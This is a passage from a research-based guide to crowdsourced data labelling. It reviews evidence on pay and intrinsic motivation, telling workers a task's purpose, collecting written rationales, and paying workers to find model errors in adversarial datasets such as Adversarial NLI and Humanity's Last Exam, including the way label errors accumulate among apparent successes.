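Economists have since questioned the evidence on other grounds. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce (2022), in *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, reviewed more than 100 tests and found that typical experiments did not report a full set of performance measures. In their own version of the experiment, they paid people for an interesting activity, then unexpectedly withdrew the pay in the next session. Output, productivity and quitting fitted ordinary economic theory better than the idea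 that pay crowds out intrinsic motivation. There were weaker signs that disappointment over the missing pay made the work worse, much as workers did worse after Yin and colleagues cut their bonus.

Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, collected 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies. After they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of striking results to be published more often than dull ones, the average effect of pay on performance was close to zero in field experiments and weakly positive in laboratory experiments. These results are evidence against large gains from pay, but they don't support large losses from crowding out either. Cala and colleagues also cite Esteves-Sorenson and Broce's finding that the median experiment in 82 papers had only 15 people in each group. A comparison of two groups that size can reliably detect only differences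 of at least about one standard deviation, which is 2.5 times the largest effect that Deci and colleagues reported.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Deci and colleagues measured what people do after the reward ends, but requesters care about the labels workers produce while they are being paid. On that question, *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014) combined 183 samples from schools, workplaces and sport. Intrinsic motivation predicted the quality of work better than incentives did, while incentives were better at predicting quantity. These are correlations, so they don't show that increasing people's motivation would improve their work.

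Few crowdworkers would label photographs without pay, so a small payment has little intrinsic motivation to crowd out. Consistent with this, a 5-cent bonus in the proofreading experiment by Ho and colleagues made little or no difference and did no clear harm. Crowding out is a more serious risk with volunteers, or with specialists who take a job mainly because it interests them.

### The tumour-cell experiment

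Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, hired 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers, 1,318 in the United States and 1,153 in India, to mark cells in medical images. The job looked like any other on the site, and workers did not know they were in an experiment. Chandler and Kapelner assigned each worker at random to one of three framings:

- The purpose group watched a video that thanked them and explained that they were helping researchers identify tumour cells.
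- The no-context group got the same instructions, but the video called the cells "objects of interest" and gave no reason for the work.
- The discarded group got the no-context version and a warning that nobody would save their labels, because the requester was only testing the system. They would still be paid.

All workers had to watch the video and pass a quiz before earning anything. The first image paid 10 cents, the second 9, and so on down to 2 cents, and workers could stop after any image. Every image contained the same 90 cells in a different arrangement, so Chandler and Kapelner could measure how close each click came to the centre of a cell.

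| | Purpose | No context | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Average images, among those who labelled any | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |

Explaining the purpose had its clearest effect on how much work people did. For every 1,000 people who started the job, the version that explained the purpose in a few sentences produced about 5,740 labelled images, 23% more than the roughly 4,660 from the version with no context.

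The accuracy figures in the table count each worker once. Chandler and Kapelner's main analysis counts each image once, which gives more weight to people who labeled many. In that analysis, telling workers the purpose raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, with a margin of error from about −3 to +4 points. Workers were also about 14 points less accurate after their tenth image than in their first five, so some of the extra images were labeled poorly.

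Telling workers that their labels would be discarded lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. They may have worked less carefully because the work seemed pointless, or because the warning also removed the risk of rejection. In Ho and colleagues' experiment, guaranteeing the base pay alone made proofreaders miss more typos. The survey at the end of the job also favours the risk of rejection as the explanation. On a scale from 1 to 5, workers in the discarded group rated the task's meaning at 3.44, almost the same as the no-context group's 3.54, while the purpose group gave it 4.37. However, only people who finished the job answered, and those most discouraged by the warning may already have left.

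Chandler and Kapelner expected Indian workers to respond less to being told the purpose of the work, because more of them relied on Mechanical Turk as their main income. The table shows each country's change from its no-context group, in percentage points.

| | Purpose, US | Purpose, India | Discarded, US | Discarded, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | +5.1 | −2.3 | −2.3 | −6.8 |
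| Labelled five or more | +8.9 | +7.0 | −5.0 | −1.6 |
| Accuracy within two pixels | +3.9 | −3.1 | −6.1 | −8.7 |

The figure of −2.3 points for Indian workers who were told the purpose is probably a misprint. American workers gained 5.1 points and the two groups were similar in size, so the combined figure could not be +4.6 if Indian workers had lost 2.3. A rise of about 4 points in India would fit both the combined figure and Chandler and Kapelner's statement that they found no difference between the countries. The text also gives slightly larger gains in the share who labelled five or more images, at 9.5 points in the United States and 8.4 in India.

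Accuracy is the only outcome on which the effect of telling workers the purpose may have differed between the countries. It seems to have made American workers slightly more accurate and Indian workers slightly less accurate. The difference between the two effects is about twice its standard error, but with this many comparisons, one difference of that size could well be chance.

Chandler and Kapelner also report that people in the purpose group worked for $1.34 an hour, compared with $1.41 for people given no context. The difference was not statistically significant. It may also have arisen because the pay per image fell as people did more, so those who did more images spent more of their time on the worst-paid ones.

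### Working for a charity or a company

In *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance* (2011), Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues told some Mechanical Turk workers that the job was for a non-profit organisation and others that it was for a company, and varied the pay per task within each group. Workers who thought they were helping the non-profit were more accurate. Higher pay made people do the work sooner but not more accurately. Rogstadius and colleagues found no crowding out and suggest that pay and a good cause reinforced each other.

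The accuracy gain that Rogstadius and colleagues found conflicts with Chandler and Kapelner's tumour-cell experiment, where a worthy purpose mainly increased the amount of work. The comparison groups may explain the difference. Chandler and Kapelner compared a good cause with no information, while Rogstadius and colleagues compared it with a profit-making company, for which workers may have been less careful than usual, rather than more careful for the non-profit. A third group with no information about the client would have shown which was true.

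Larger comparisons give less reason to expect much from non-monetary appeals. Shaw, Horton and Chen tested fourteen incentives, and the purely social ones had no clear effect on accuracy. In DellaVigna and Pope's key-pressing experiment, telling people about their rank, other people's scores or the importance of the task increased their output, but each message increased it less than paying 1 cent per 1,000 points did.

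### Volunteers

Some projects collect labels without paying anyone. OpenAssistant, a 2023 project to build an open chatbot, gathered about 161,000 messages and 461,000 quality ratings from more than 13,500 volunteers. On public model-comparison sites such as Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In return, they use the models for free.

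These projects show that volunteers will do a great deal of this work if the cause or the tool interests them. They do not show that paid workers would do as well without pay, because people who found the work dull never joined or soon left. A requester who sought volunteers for a less interesting job, such as sorting a retailer's search results, would probably get few.

Volunteers also choose what to work on. OpenAssistant covered 35 languages, but about 71% of the messages were in English or Spanish. A volunteer project depends on the languages its supporters speak and can't order 5,000 messages in Swahili as a paying requester can. The voters on comparison sites are mostly people who already use chatbots and like trying new ones, so their votes are a doubtful guide to what other users prefer. But voters have an advantage over paid raters because they asked the question and know what they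 wanted from the answer.

If a volunteer project later gets some money, spending it on a token payment for each label is risky. In Gneezy and Rustichini's study, teenagers collecting donations raised less when they were paid 1% of what they collected than when they were paid nothing. It is safer to pay a proper rate or spend the money on something else, such as better software.

### What to tell workers

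Telling workers the purpose costs almost nothing, so a requester doesn't need strong evidence to do it. On an open platform, it will probably lead more people to finish the first item and go on to do more. A small pilot won't show whether it worked, because reliably detecting a rise from 76% to 81% in the share of workers who complete an item takes more than 1,000 workers for each version. A stated purpose probably won't fix inaccurate labels, and requesters should still cap the number of items per worker if long sessions make people careless.

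The stated purpose also has to be true. Chandler and Kapelner's images were composites made in Photoshop from cells whose positions they already knew, so the labels did not help anyone identify tumours. They acknowledge that the design required deception, and advise researchers who copy it to expect an ethics board to make them explain this to workers afterwards. A company that invents a good cause usually has no ethics board overseeing it. It takes extra work from people who believe they are helping patients, and workers who find out have reason to distrust the next requester who really is working on cancer.

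An honest requester may have to disclose a purpose that puts some workers off, such as building a surveillance system or a chatbot that might replace them. Losing those workers is a drawback, and it may also change the labels if they judge the items differently from those who stay. But the alternative is to get their help by hiding a purpose they would have objected to.

Contractors who work through vendors often have no chance to object. Confidentiality terms commonly hide the client's name, and a project may have only a code name, so a contractor can grade a model's answers for months without learning whose model it is or what the grades are for. In effect, they are like the workers who did the tumour-cell job without being told its purpose. Chandler and Kapelner warn that their results may not extend to longer employment, so nobody knows how much the missing context lowers the quality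 of these contractors' work. A client can keep its name secret and still let the vendor tell raters that, for example, their comparisons will train a chatbot to give clearer answers to medical questions.

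## Asking workers to write down their reasons

When a requester explains what a job is for, information passes from the requester to the worker. A rationale, which is a worker's written or highlighted reason for a label, passes information the other way. Requesters ask for rationales for three purposes:

- **Thinking.** A worker who has to justify an answer may look harder before giving it, even if nobody reads the justification.
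- **Checking.** The requester or a second worker can judge whether the label makes sense without redoing the whole task.
- **Training.** A rationale can tell a model more than the label does, such as which words in a film review made it negative.

The purpose affects the form that the requester should choose.

| Form | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text highlighted in or copied from the item | Software can confirm that it comes from the item and compare it with other workers' choices | Cannot express a reason that isn't in the text |
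| Free text | Can express any reason | Hard to check, and one sentence can serve for many items |
| Choice from a list | Quick to give and easy to count | Offers only reasons the requester thought of, and is easy to click at random |

Workers' written reasons can easily be poor if nobody checks them. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) examined a public dataset of common-sense questions with crowdsourced explanations. It reports that 119 of 1,221 questions had the same explanation, "Rivers flow trough valleys" [sic], which seemed to fit only one of them. Nangia and colleagues had the same problem with their question writers, about half of whose justifications were copies or near copies.

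Highlighting is easier to check but can be slow. For *ERASER* (2019), a collection of tests for models that give reasons, researchers paid people to mark all the evidence in a document. Film reviews took 5 minutes each and cost about 71 cents, at $8.50 an hour. Medical articles took professionals 31 minutes and cost $13 each. A third set took Mechanical Turk workers 21 minutes for $1.50, or about $4.30 an hour. The researchers had not expected the work to take so long and did not intend to pay so little.

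### Rationales for search results

*Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) tested whether rationales improve labels when the requester ignores their content. Mechanical Turk workers read a search request and a web page and rated the page's relevance on a four-point scale. The researchers used existing labels from the official assessors of a yearly search-engine evaluation as the answer key for the 700 pages. They did not require a minimum approval rating or use gold questions.

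Workers produced 3,500 labels under each of three designs, always for 5 cents per label. In the first, workers gave only a label. In the second, they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support it. In the third, one worker gave a label and a rationale, then four reviewers saw both and either confirmed the label or changed it. In the table, a label counts as correct if it falls on the right side of the line between relevant and not relevant.

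| What the requester buys for each page | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One label | $0.05 | 65% |
| One label with a rationale | $0.05 | 80% |
| One label with a rationale, plus one review | $0.10 | 85% |
| Five labels | $0.25 | 86% |
| Five labels with rationales | $0.25 | 92% |
| One label with a rationale, plus four reviews | $0.25 | 96% |

The figures for five workers come from a statistical method that weights each worker's labels by the worker's estimated reliability. One label and one review were about as accurate as five plain labels and cost two-fifths as much.

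The gain from 65% to 80% may be exaggerated, because the 65% looks too low. Five workers who are each right 65% of the time and make independent errors would reach only 76% by majority vote, and shared errors normally lower that figure. But *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), a longer analysis of the same experiment, reports that a majority vote of five plain labels was right 84% of the time. The gain from 84% to 92% by majority vote of five labels is easier to believe.

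Workers who did 20 or more tasks averaged 27 seconds per task without a rationale and 29 seconds with one. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that workers have to find the evidence anyway, so copying it adds little time. These workers did about half of the work but were only 8% of the total, and they took longer to reach their usual speed when they had to give rationales. In the 2007 study that introduced the idea, one of the authors and two students highlighted words in film reviews, which doubled the labelling time. The two-second difference may therefore not hold when workers do only a few items each.

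Kutlu and colleagues also point out a possible flaw in paying the same for both versions. Workers who expected the rationale to take longer may have avoided the job, abandoned it or rushed. If careless workers were the most likely to stay away, some of the gain came from selection rather than from thinking harder. To test whether differences in experience explained the gain, they compared experienced and inexperienced workers on the 43% of the data that remained after a later loss. Accuracy was higher with rationales in both groups (78.5% versus 63% for experienced workers and 74.7% versus 61.5% for the rest), so a difference in experience does not explain the gain. A difference in carefulness still might, in which case a requester who already screens workers would gain less from rationales than this experiment suggests.

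### Using the rationales to check labels

The review stage shows that a requester can catch mistakes by reading rationales. One worker marked a page "definitely not relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, but copied a passage about dogs that needed a home. The reviewer realised that the label was probably a mistake and corrected it. McDonnell and colleagues found that review corrected 82% of the wrong labels and made none of the right ones wrong. Those figures imply a final accuracy of 96%, which matches the result for four reviewers. Accuracy was 85% with a single reviewer, so a requester who buys only one review should expect a smaller improvement.

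Rationales can also expose a bad answer key. In a pilot with a different set of official labels, the workers agreed with one another and with one of the researchers, but not with the key. The key included no reasons for its labels, so the researchers never found out why it differed, and they stopped using it.

A cheaper check is to compare rationales automatically. McDonnell and colleagues discarded labels whose copied passages overlapped little with other workers' passages, and accuracy with five labels rose from 92% to 96%. *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) was a larger study that collected about 25,000 labels, and the same filter made them less accurate. Two careful people can support the same answer with different passages, so a requester should test the filter on items with known answers before using it.

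Copied text works badly as a rationale for negative answers. One passage can prove that a page is relevant, but no single passage can prove that a whole page is irrelevant. For irrelevant pages, some workers copied a typical sentence and others wrote "N/A". Kutlu and colleagues considered dropping the requirement for pages marked "not relevant", but that would have made "not relevant" the answer that took the least work. A requester who wants honest answers should make every option take about the same effort, perhaps by asking for a different kind of rationale when the answer is no.

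### Letting workers read each other's reasons

If one worker knows a rule that the others have missed, a majority vote will overrule that worker. Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016), in *MicroTalk*, tried to give such workers a chance to persuade the rest. Their task was the one that Liu and colleagues used for gated instruction, deciding whether a sentence shows that a person lived in a place. Their system worked in three steps:

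1. A worker gives an answer.
2. If the system has no stored argument for that answer, the worker writes one.
3. If the system has an argument for the opposite answer, the worker reads it and may switch.

In the first test, 51 workers gave answers without reasons, and 59% of those answers were right. Another 116 workers wrote a justification for every answer and then read an opposing argument. Before reading it they got 66% right, and afterwards 71%. More than half of the improvement came before anyone saw another worker's reasons, which fits McDonnell's finding. The researchers could not rule out that the longer job had kept a different kind of worker. They chose the opposing arguments from the most accurate workers in an earlier run, which a requester without an answer key cannot do.

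In an early prototype, bad arguments also persuaded almost as many workers to drop a right answer as good arguments persuaded to drop a wrong one. Drapeau and colleagues then compared workers' arguments with arguments the researchers wrote. Workers switched answers 46% of the time after reading the researchers' arguments and 20% of the time after reading other workers', but about the same share of switches led to the right answer. The system keeps one argument for each answer and shows it to everyone who disagrees, so a single persuasive but wrong argument can mislead all of them into giving the same wrong label.

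Drapeau and colleagues addressed this by keeping only workers who wrote complex justifications, as measured by a formula for school reading level. These workers' accuracy rose from 63% to 78% after they read opposing arguments. With this filter, the full system reached 84% accuracy, compared with 64% for the same money when independent answers were combined by the reliability-weighting method and 58% when they were combined by majority vote. The median worker took 25 minutes to label 20 sentences and give reasons, compared with 15 minutes for answers alone.

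The 20 sentences were among those earlier workers had found hardest, so the gain on an ordinary job would be much smaller. The reading-level filter is also doubtful. A later team from the same university found that the filter had little effect in pilots, and that once workers had proper training, the complexity of their writing no longer predicted their accuracy.

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018), from the same team, replaced the stored argument with a live conversation. It paired two workers who had given different answers and let them argue by text chat until they agreed or gave up. Workers first had to pass a tutorial that taught the rules and what a good justification looks like. Each rule had a short name, and workers used these names in 70% of discussions.

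Discussion raised workers' accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for a copy of the earlier system, in which workers read stored arguments. A discussion took 225 seconds and paid 50 cents, while reading an argument took 14 seconds and paid 5 cents. Workers in the discussion group averaged 7.7 discussions over seven or eight questions, and those in the other group averaged 16.8 arguments over 23 questions. Each additional right answer therefore cost about $3.00 with discussion and 54 cents with stored arguments, not counting pay for the first answers and the written justifications. Discussion suits a small number of valuable items, such as gold questions that the requester will use many times.

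In a second experiment, 12 workers each solved seven word puzzles with up to ten possible answers. Their accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%, or 83 right answers out of 84. Chen and colleagues had designed each puzzle to have one answer that experts could defend against all the others, so a worker with the right answer also had the best argument. They also paid workers extra for ending with the right answer.

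In many labelling jobs, some disagreements can't be resolved. Schaekermann et al. (2018) object that earlier studies of this kind assumed they all could be. On matters of taste, a discussion can erase real differences, just as a calibration session can, and the more articulate worker's view may prevail.

### Reasons for preferences

Some preference datasets, such as Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference (2024), include a written reason for each comparison. Nvidia collected the reasons to make the data easier to interpret. The best reward model in the accompanying paper was trained on the comparisons and separate ratings, not on the reasons.

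In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) studied what people's reasons reveal when they disagree. Twenty people each compared the same 600 pairs of app screens designed by language models. Two participants chose the same screen only 62% of the time on average (Krippendorff's alpha 0.25). The researchers then picked the 106 pairs on which the vote had split 10–10 or 11–9. Thirteen of the participants reviewed these pairs with their earlier choices shown, wrote a short reason for each choice and could change it.

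Participants kept 92.7% of their choices, changing about 100 of the 1,378. This suggests that the even splits came from lasting differences in taste rather than careless clicking, but the evidence is weak because participants could see their earlier choices and people like to appear consistent. A second group that chose again without seeing its earlier answers would have shown how stable the choices were.

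The text of the reasons is more informative. People kept mentioning the same few considerations, such as how many images a screen had and whether it was light or dark, but wanted opposite things. Some also cared more about readability and others about polish. Peng and colleagues compared each person's reasons on one half of the design requests with those on the other half and found that these leanings persisted, with a correlation of 0.92 for readability against polish and 0.53 for light against dark. When agreement is low, reasons like these can show a requester whether workers misunderstood the question or like different things.

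The study gives little evidence that the reasons improve predictions. Peng and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, a language model, eight of a person's choices and asked it to predict others. It was right 56.8% of the time, and 58.0% when it first wrote a guide to that person's taste based on the considerations found in the written reasons. A model that used only the choices of that person and the other participants was right 62.1% of the time.

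Older work on simpler tasks is more encouraging. Drapeau and colleagues cite studies in which highlighted words or image regions improved classifiers, because the highlights mark which part of the item the model should learn from. A reason such as "the tone is friendlier" doesn't identify a specific part of an answer, so a model may gain less from it.

### What can go wrong

People can give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then sometimes used a card trick to hand them the photo they had rejected. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, many explained why they had preferred the face they hadn't chosen. So a fluent written reason is weak evidence that a worker thought before choosing a label.

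Giving reasons can also change the judgment itself. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. The ratings correlated 0.55 with expert tasters' ratings, but only 0.11 when students first had to write down why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson and Schooler suggested that people focus on reasons that are easy to put into words and then adjust their opinion to fit. A worker comparing two chatbot answers may likewise favour the one with a feature that is easy to name, such as a numbered list, over the one that is clearer in a way that is hard to describe.

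Peng and colleagues found signs that people's stated preferences can differ from their choices. Some people who said they liked minimal screens chose denser ones when the extra information helped them browse. In a test with 12 new users, screens picked by the choice-based model won 60% of comparisons, while screens picked by a language model that read each user's written description of their taste won 51%. This does not cleanly show that choices are a better guide than descriptions, because the choice-based model could also draw on earlier participants' labels. In the offline test, it was already 61.1% accurate before a new person had made any choices.

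Chatbots weaken the case for rationales as a check on effort. In 2016 McDonnell and colleagues could reasonably assume that inventing a plausible reason for a random answer took at least as much work as doing the task. Now a worker can get a reason for either answer from a chatbot in seconds. Chen and colleagues blocked pasting and set minimum lengths, but a worker can still retype a chatbot's text or ask it for a passage to copy. Such reasons may also mislead reviewers, since *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that reasons written by language models sway people's judgments of how plausible an answer is. A short live conversation with a worker about one of their recent labels is harder to fake, but practical only for a small, stable group.

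### Every item or a sample

The relative cost of a written reason depends on how long the label takes without it. Participants in Peng and colleagues' study spent 2.5 to 4 hours on 600 comparisons, or 15 to 24 seconds each. In the second session, they spent 3.5 to 5 hours writing reasons for 106 pairs, or two to three minutes each. At the study's pay of $15.55 an hour, a comparison cost about 8 cents and a reason about 62 cents. At those rates, 10,000 comparisons would cost about $840 without reasons. A reason for every item would add about $6,200, and reasons for a random 5% would add about $310.

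Asking for a rationale on every item makes sense when the evidence is in the text and a written rule decides the answer, as when workers judge search results or label facts stated in a sentence. Workers have to find the evidence anyway, and one label with a reviewed rationale may replace several plain labels. Rationales are also worth paying for when mistakes have serious consequences and there are too few experts to label each item twice. Workers should know before they start that they must give a rationale, because the benefit comes from looking for the evidence before choosing a label.

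For matters of taste, requesters usually need reasons for only a random sample of the labels. Workers should record each choice before learning that the requester wants a reason, so that the need to explain does not affect the choice, although they will come to expect the question if it appears often. If a worker then revises the choice, the requester should keep both versions. Collecting extra reasons on pairs that split the workers evenly can help in revising the instructions, but those pairs are unusual, so the requester should not treat their reasons as typical of the whole job.

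## Paying people to find a model's mistakes

In adversarial data collection, workers write or find inputs that a model gets wrong, and the requester uses these inputs to test the model or to train a better one. In the jobs described so far, workers mostly judge items that someone else supplies. Adversarial workers usually see the model's answer at once and can try again. Requesters pay them per success, per hour or by prize, often with a small base payment for trying.

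A worker's attempt counts as a success when the model's answer differs from the worker's. Sometimes the worker is wrong, so the quality of the data depends heavily on who checks the answers and whether workers receive the bonus only after the check.

### Paying more for confident mistakes

In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid Mechanical Turk workers to find web pages that fooled two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. Advertisers use such classifiers to keep their adverts off offensive pages. Checking random pages finds few of the worst mistakes, because hate speech makes up less than 0.1% of web pages. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that it missed.

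Workers earned 1 cent for every five web addresses they submitted and up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier got wrong. Attenberg and colleagues needed four attempts to make this work:

1. Workers submitted addresses and waited while trusted people judged the pages. This took between a few minutes and a few hours, so workers couldn't tell whether they were doing well.
2. The system showed the classifier's verdict at once and credited a provisional bonus, which became cash after the judges confirmed the mistake. Workers then sent mostly harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find. Some submitted random pages and always insisted that the classifier was wrong.
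3. The researchers split the job in two, one for offensive pages that the classifier had passed and one for harmless pages that it had flagged. The system could now immediately reject pages that did not fit the job.
4. They tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. A mistake made with full confidence earned 50 cents and one made with 75% confidence earned proportionally less. Workers also got a small bonus for pages on which the classifier was right but unsure.

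The last rule is there because the requester can't easily find confident mistakes in other ways. Developers can look for mistakes among the cases where a classifier has low confidence, but that search misses mistakes made with high confidence.

In the hate speech job, 27% of the submitted pages were real mistakes, compared with 9% of the pages in a conventional check that sampled evenly across the classifier's confidence levels. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. A quarter of the mistakes that workers found were pages that the classifier had labeled harmless with complete confidence. The mistakes also formed patterns, since a new classifier trained on some of them could classify the others. That classifier did poorly on the mistakes from the conventional check, so the two methods found different weaknesses.

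Comparing the percentages somewhat favors the workers, because they could test pages privately and submit only the promising ones, while the reviewers had to judge every page in their sample. But the pay was low. At a 27% success rate, each confirmed mistake cost at most 51 cents in worker pay, plus the cost of judging three or four submissions.

Paying most for confident mistakes also carries a risk, because when a worker disagrees with a confident classifier, the worker is often wrong. The scheme therefore needs the trusted judges, whom Attenberg and colleagues recruited separately from the workers to prevent cheating. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 contest that applied the idea to photographs and rewarded entrants for finding images that leading models misclassified.

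### How later datasets paid and checked

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, gave Mechanical Turk workers a short passage and asked them to write a statement that, given the passage, was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Workers saw the probability the model assigned to each label, and had up to five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds to write a statement the model mislabelled. When a worker succeeded, two other workers labelled the statement, and a third settled any disagreement.

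Nie and colleagues paid workers a bonus only if the model was wrong and other people confirmed the worker's label. After each round they trained a stronger model on the new data, and they raised the pay as the job got harder. In the second and third rounds, they tested each attempt against a model picked at random from several versions, so workers could not profit from the quirks of a single version.

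Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, paid $2 for a task in which workers wrote up to five questions about a passage that a model answered wrongly. They ran the job against three models of increasing strength:

| Model to beat | Attempts that beat it | Average time per task | Pay per hour | Questions that other people could answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 9.2 minutes | $13.05 | 88.0% |
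| BERT | 47.1% | 12.0 minutes | $9.97 | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 11.4 minutes | $10.49 | 82.6% |

The workers were paid a fixed price per task, so their hourly pay fell by about a fifth when they faced a better model. A requester who pays per success has to raise the rate as the model improves, as Nie and colleagues did.

Bartolo and colleagues checked a sample of each worker's tasks, rising from 6 of the first 10 to 11 of the first 100. They removed anyone who fell below 80% from the job and discarded all of that person's work. They also had three other people answer each question meant for testing, and dropped those that nobody answered as the writer had. This check is lenient because it requires only one match, but it can still remove valid questions that are hard. The project produced 36,000 questions for about $27,000, or 75 cents each.

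*Dynabench* (2021) turned this method into a public website where researchers collect data in repeated rounds against the best current models. Its founders wanted tests that would go out of date more slowly than fixed ones.

Two other datasets used people instead of a model as the opponent. For *QuALITY* (2021), two writers each wrote ten questions about a long article, and checkers earned 50 cents for each question they answered correctly. Other people answered the same questions with only 45 seconds to look through the article. The hard part of the dataset consisted of the questions that these people missed and the careful readers got right. But if the checkers' bonus depends on the writer's answer, a checker who notices that the answer is wrong loses 50 cents by saying so.

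People who had or were studying for doctorates wrote the 448 science questions in GPQA, a 2023 dataset. Their bonuses grew when other experts in the subject answered correctly, and also when skilled people from other fields answered wrongly despite having web access. On these four-option questions, the experts got 65% right and the others 34%. A writer who supplied a wrong answer would probably not have earned the full bonus, because the experts would have disagreed with it. Other jobs could usefully pay separately for difficulty and answerability, though paying several experts to attempt every question is expensive.

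### Whether the data makes better models

Training on questions that fooled a model makes later models better at such questions. Nie and colleagues replaced part of a model's ordinary training data with an equal amount of their own, and its accuracy on their first-round statements rose from 45.1% to 72.6%. Its accuracy on an older test of the same skill stayed at about 92%.

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested the method in a randomised experiment with 741 question writers on Mechanical Turk. Everyone wrote questions about the same pool of 10,000 passages and earned 75 cents for every five. One group tried to fool BERT, another a similar model called ELECTRA, and a third wrote questions without a model. The first two groups earned an extra 15 cents for each question that the model got wrong, so a worker who fooled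 it with all five questions doubled their pay.

Kaushik and colleagues then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each source. On the three test sets from *Beat the AI*, RoBERTa did 6 to 10 percentage points better after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary ones. On 12 other test sets, training on ordinary questions usually produced better models. BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions on nine of the 12, and by more than ten points on six of them.

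The bonus also changed what people asked. In a set of about 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 50 in an equally large set of questions that BERT had answered wrongly. The model was probably good at finding dates, so workers asked for them less often. A few wrote puzzles about the passage's numbers that no real reader would ask, despite instructions not to. Training data made up of the successful questions therefore contains too few of the ordinary questions that a model's users will ask.

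Models trained on a random selection of the questions workers wrote to fool a model, including failed attempts, usually did better than models trained only on the successful ones. Kaushik and colleagues take this as evidence that trying to fool a model matters more than succeeding. The writers' own mistakes may be another reason. Workers received the 15-cent bonus without waiting for a check, and the researchers checked only about 20% of the questions, so the successful questions probably contained more of these mistakes than the random selection did.

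Wallace and others (2022) thought that earlier projects had stopped too soon. They ran 20 rounds on a small set of passages, each against an improved model, and compared the results with those of ordinary collection. Models trained on the adversarial data made 26% fewer errors on a test compiled by experts than models trained on ordinary data. Many rounds can cover weaknesses that one round misses, which may explain why this result is better than Kaushik's. With so few passages, though, it may not hold for new subjects. Together, the experiments support mixing adversarial data with ordinary data and collecting it over several rounds.

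### Why better models bring more wrong labels

Suppose workers write 1,000 questions with two possible answers each. They mislabel 5% of the questions, and the model is right on 90% of both the correctly labeled and the mislabeled ones.

- Of the 950 questions with correct labels, the model gets 95 wrong. These are real mistakes.
- Of the 50 with wrong labels, the model gives the right answer to 45. Each of these also looks like a mistake by the model.

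So 140 questions count as fooling the model, and 45 of them (32%) are label errors. If e is the share of wrong labels and a is the model's accuracy, the share of label errors among the apparent successes is

ea / (ea + (1 − e)(1 − a))

| Model's accuracy | Real mistakes | Label errors | Share that are label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 190 | 40 | 17% |
| 90% | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
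| 99% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |

The writers are equally careful in every row, so the number of label errors hardly changes as the model improves and makes fewer real mistakes. A requester who pays the bonus only for fooling the model therefore spends a growing share of the bonus money on wrong labels. At the rates Kaushik and colleagues paid, 15 cents a question and 15 cents a success, each real mistake costs $1.80 when the model is 90% accurate and $16.70 when it is 99% accurate.

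An audit can easily miss the problem, because the wrong labels are concentrated among the successes, which the requester keeps. A requester who checks a random sample of all 1,000 questions will find that 95% of the labels are right, and may conclude that the data is good.

The calculation assumes that writers make honest mistakes at a fixed rate. A bonus for fooling the model may raise the rate, because writers can easily earn it with a deliberately wrong label or an ambiguous question. Writers and models also both make more mistakes on difficult questions, and these two effects change the share in opposite directions.

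Nie and colleagues' results fit the pattern. The table gives each kind of apparent success as a share of all statements collected.

| Round | Confirmed by other people | Not confirmed | Share of successes not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3% | 11.4% | 38% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 8.5% | 51% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 8.9% | 51% |

Confirmed mistakes fell by more than half from the first round to the second, while unconfirmed ones fell by only a quarter. The checkers may have misjudged some unconfirmed statements that were labeled correctly. Still, training on the unconfirmed statements was far less useful than training on the same number of confirmed ones, and by the later rounds it left the model no better than guessing. The checks seem to have worked well, since a language expert who read 500 confirmed statements from each round thought only 3% to 4% were ambiguous or debatable.

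### Humanity's Last Exam

The same problem can damage a test, because a wrong answer key lowers the score of a model that answers correctly. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that developers often use to compare leading models. Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety collected the questions from academics and other specialists in late 2024. They offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. People whose questions were accepted could also become co-authors of the paper.

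Before anyone reviewed a question, the submission system tested it on several leading models, and only questions they failed could go forward. According to the organisers' paper, Phan and others (2025), about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed this stage. If 5% of the attempts, or about 3,500, came with a wrong answer, nearly all of those would have passed, because a model that solved the question correctly would not match the submitted answer. About 27% of the questions reaching the reviewers would then have had wrong answers.

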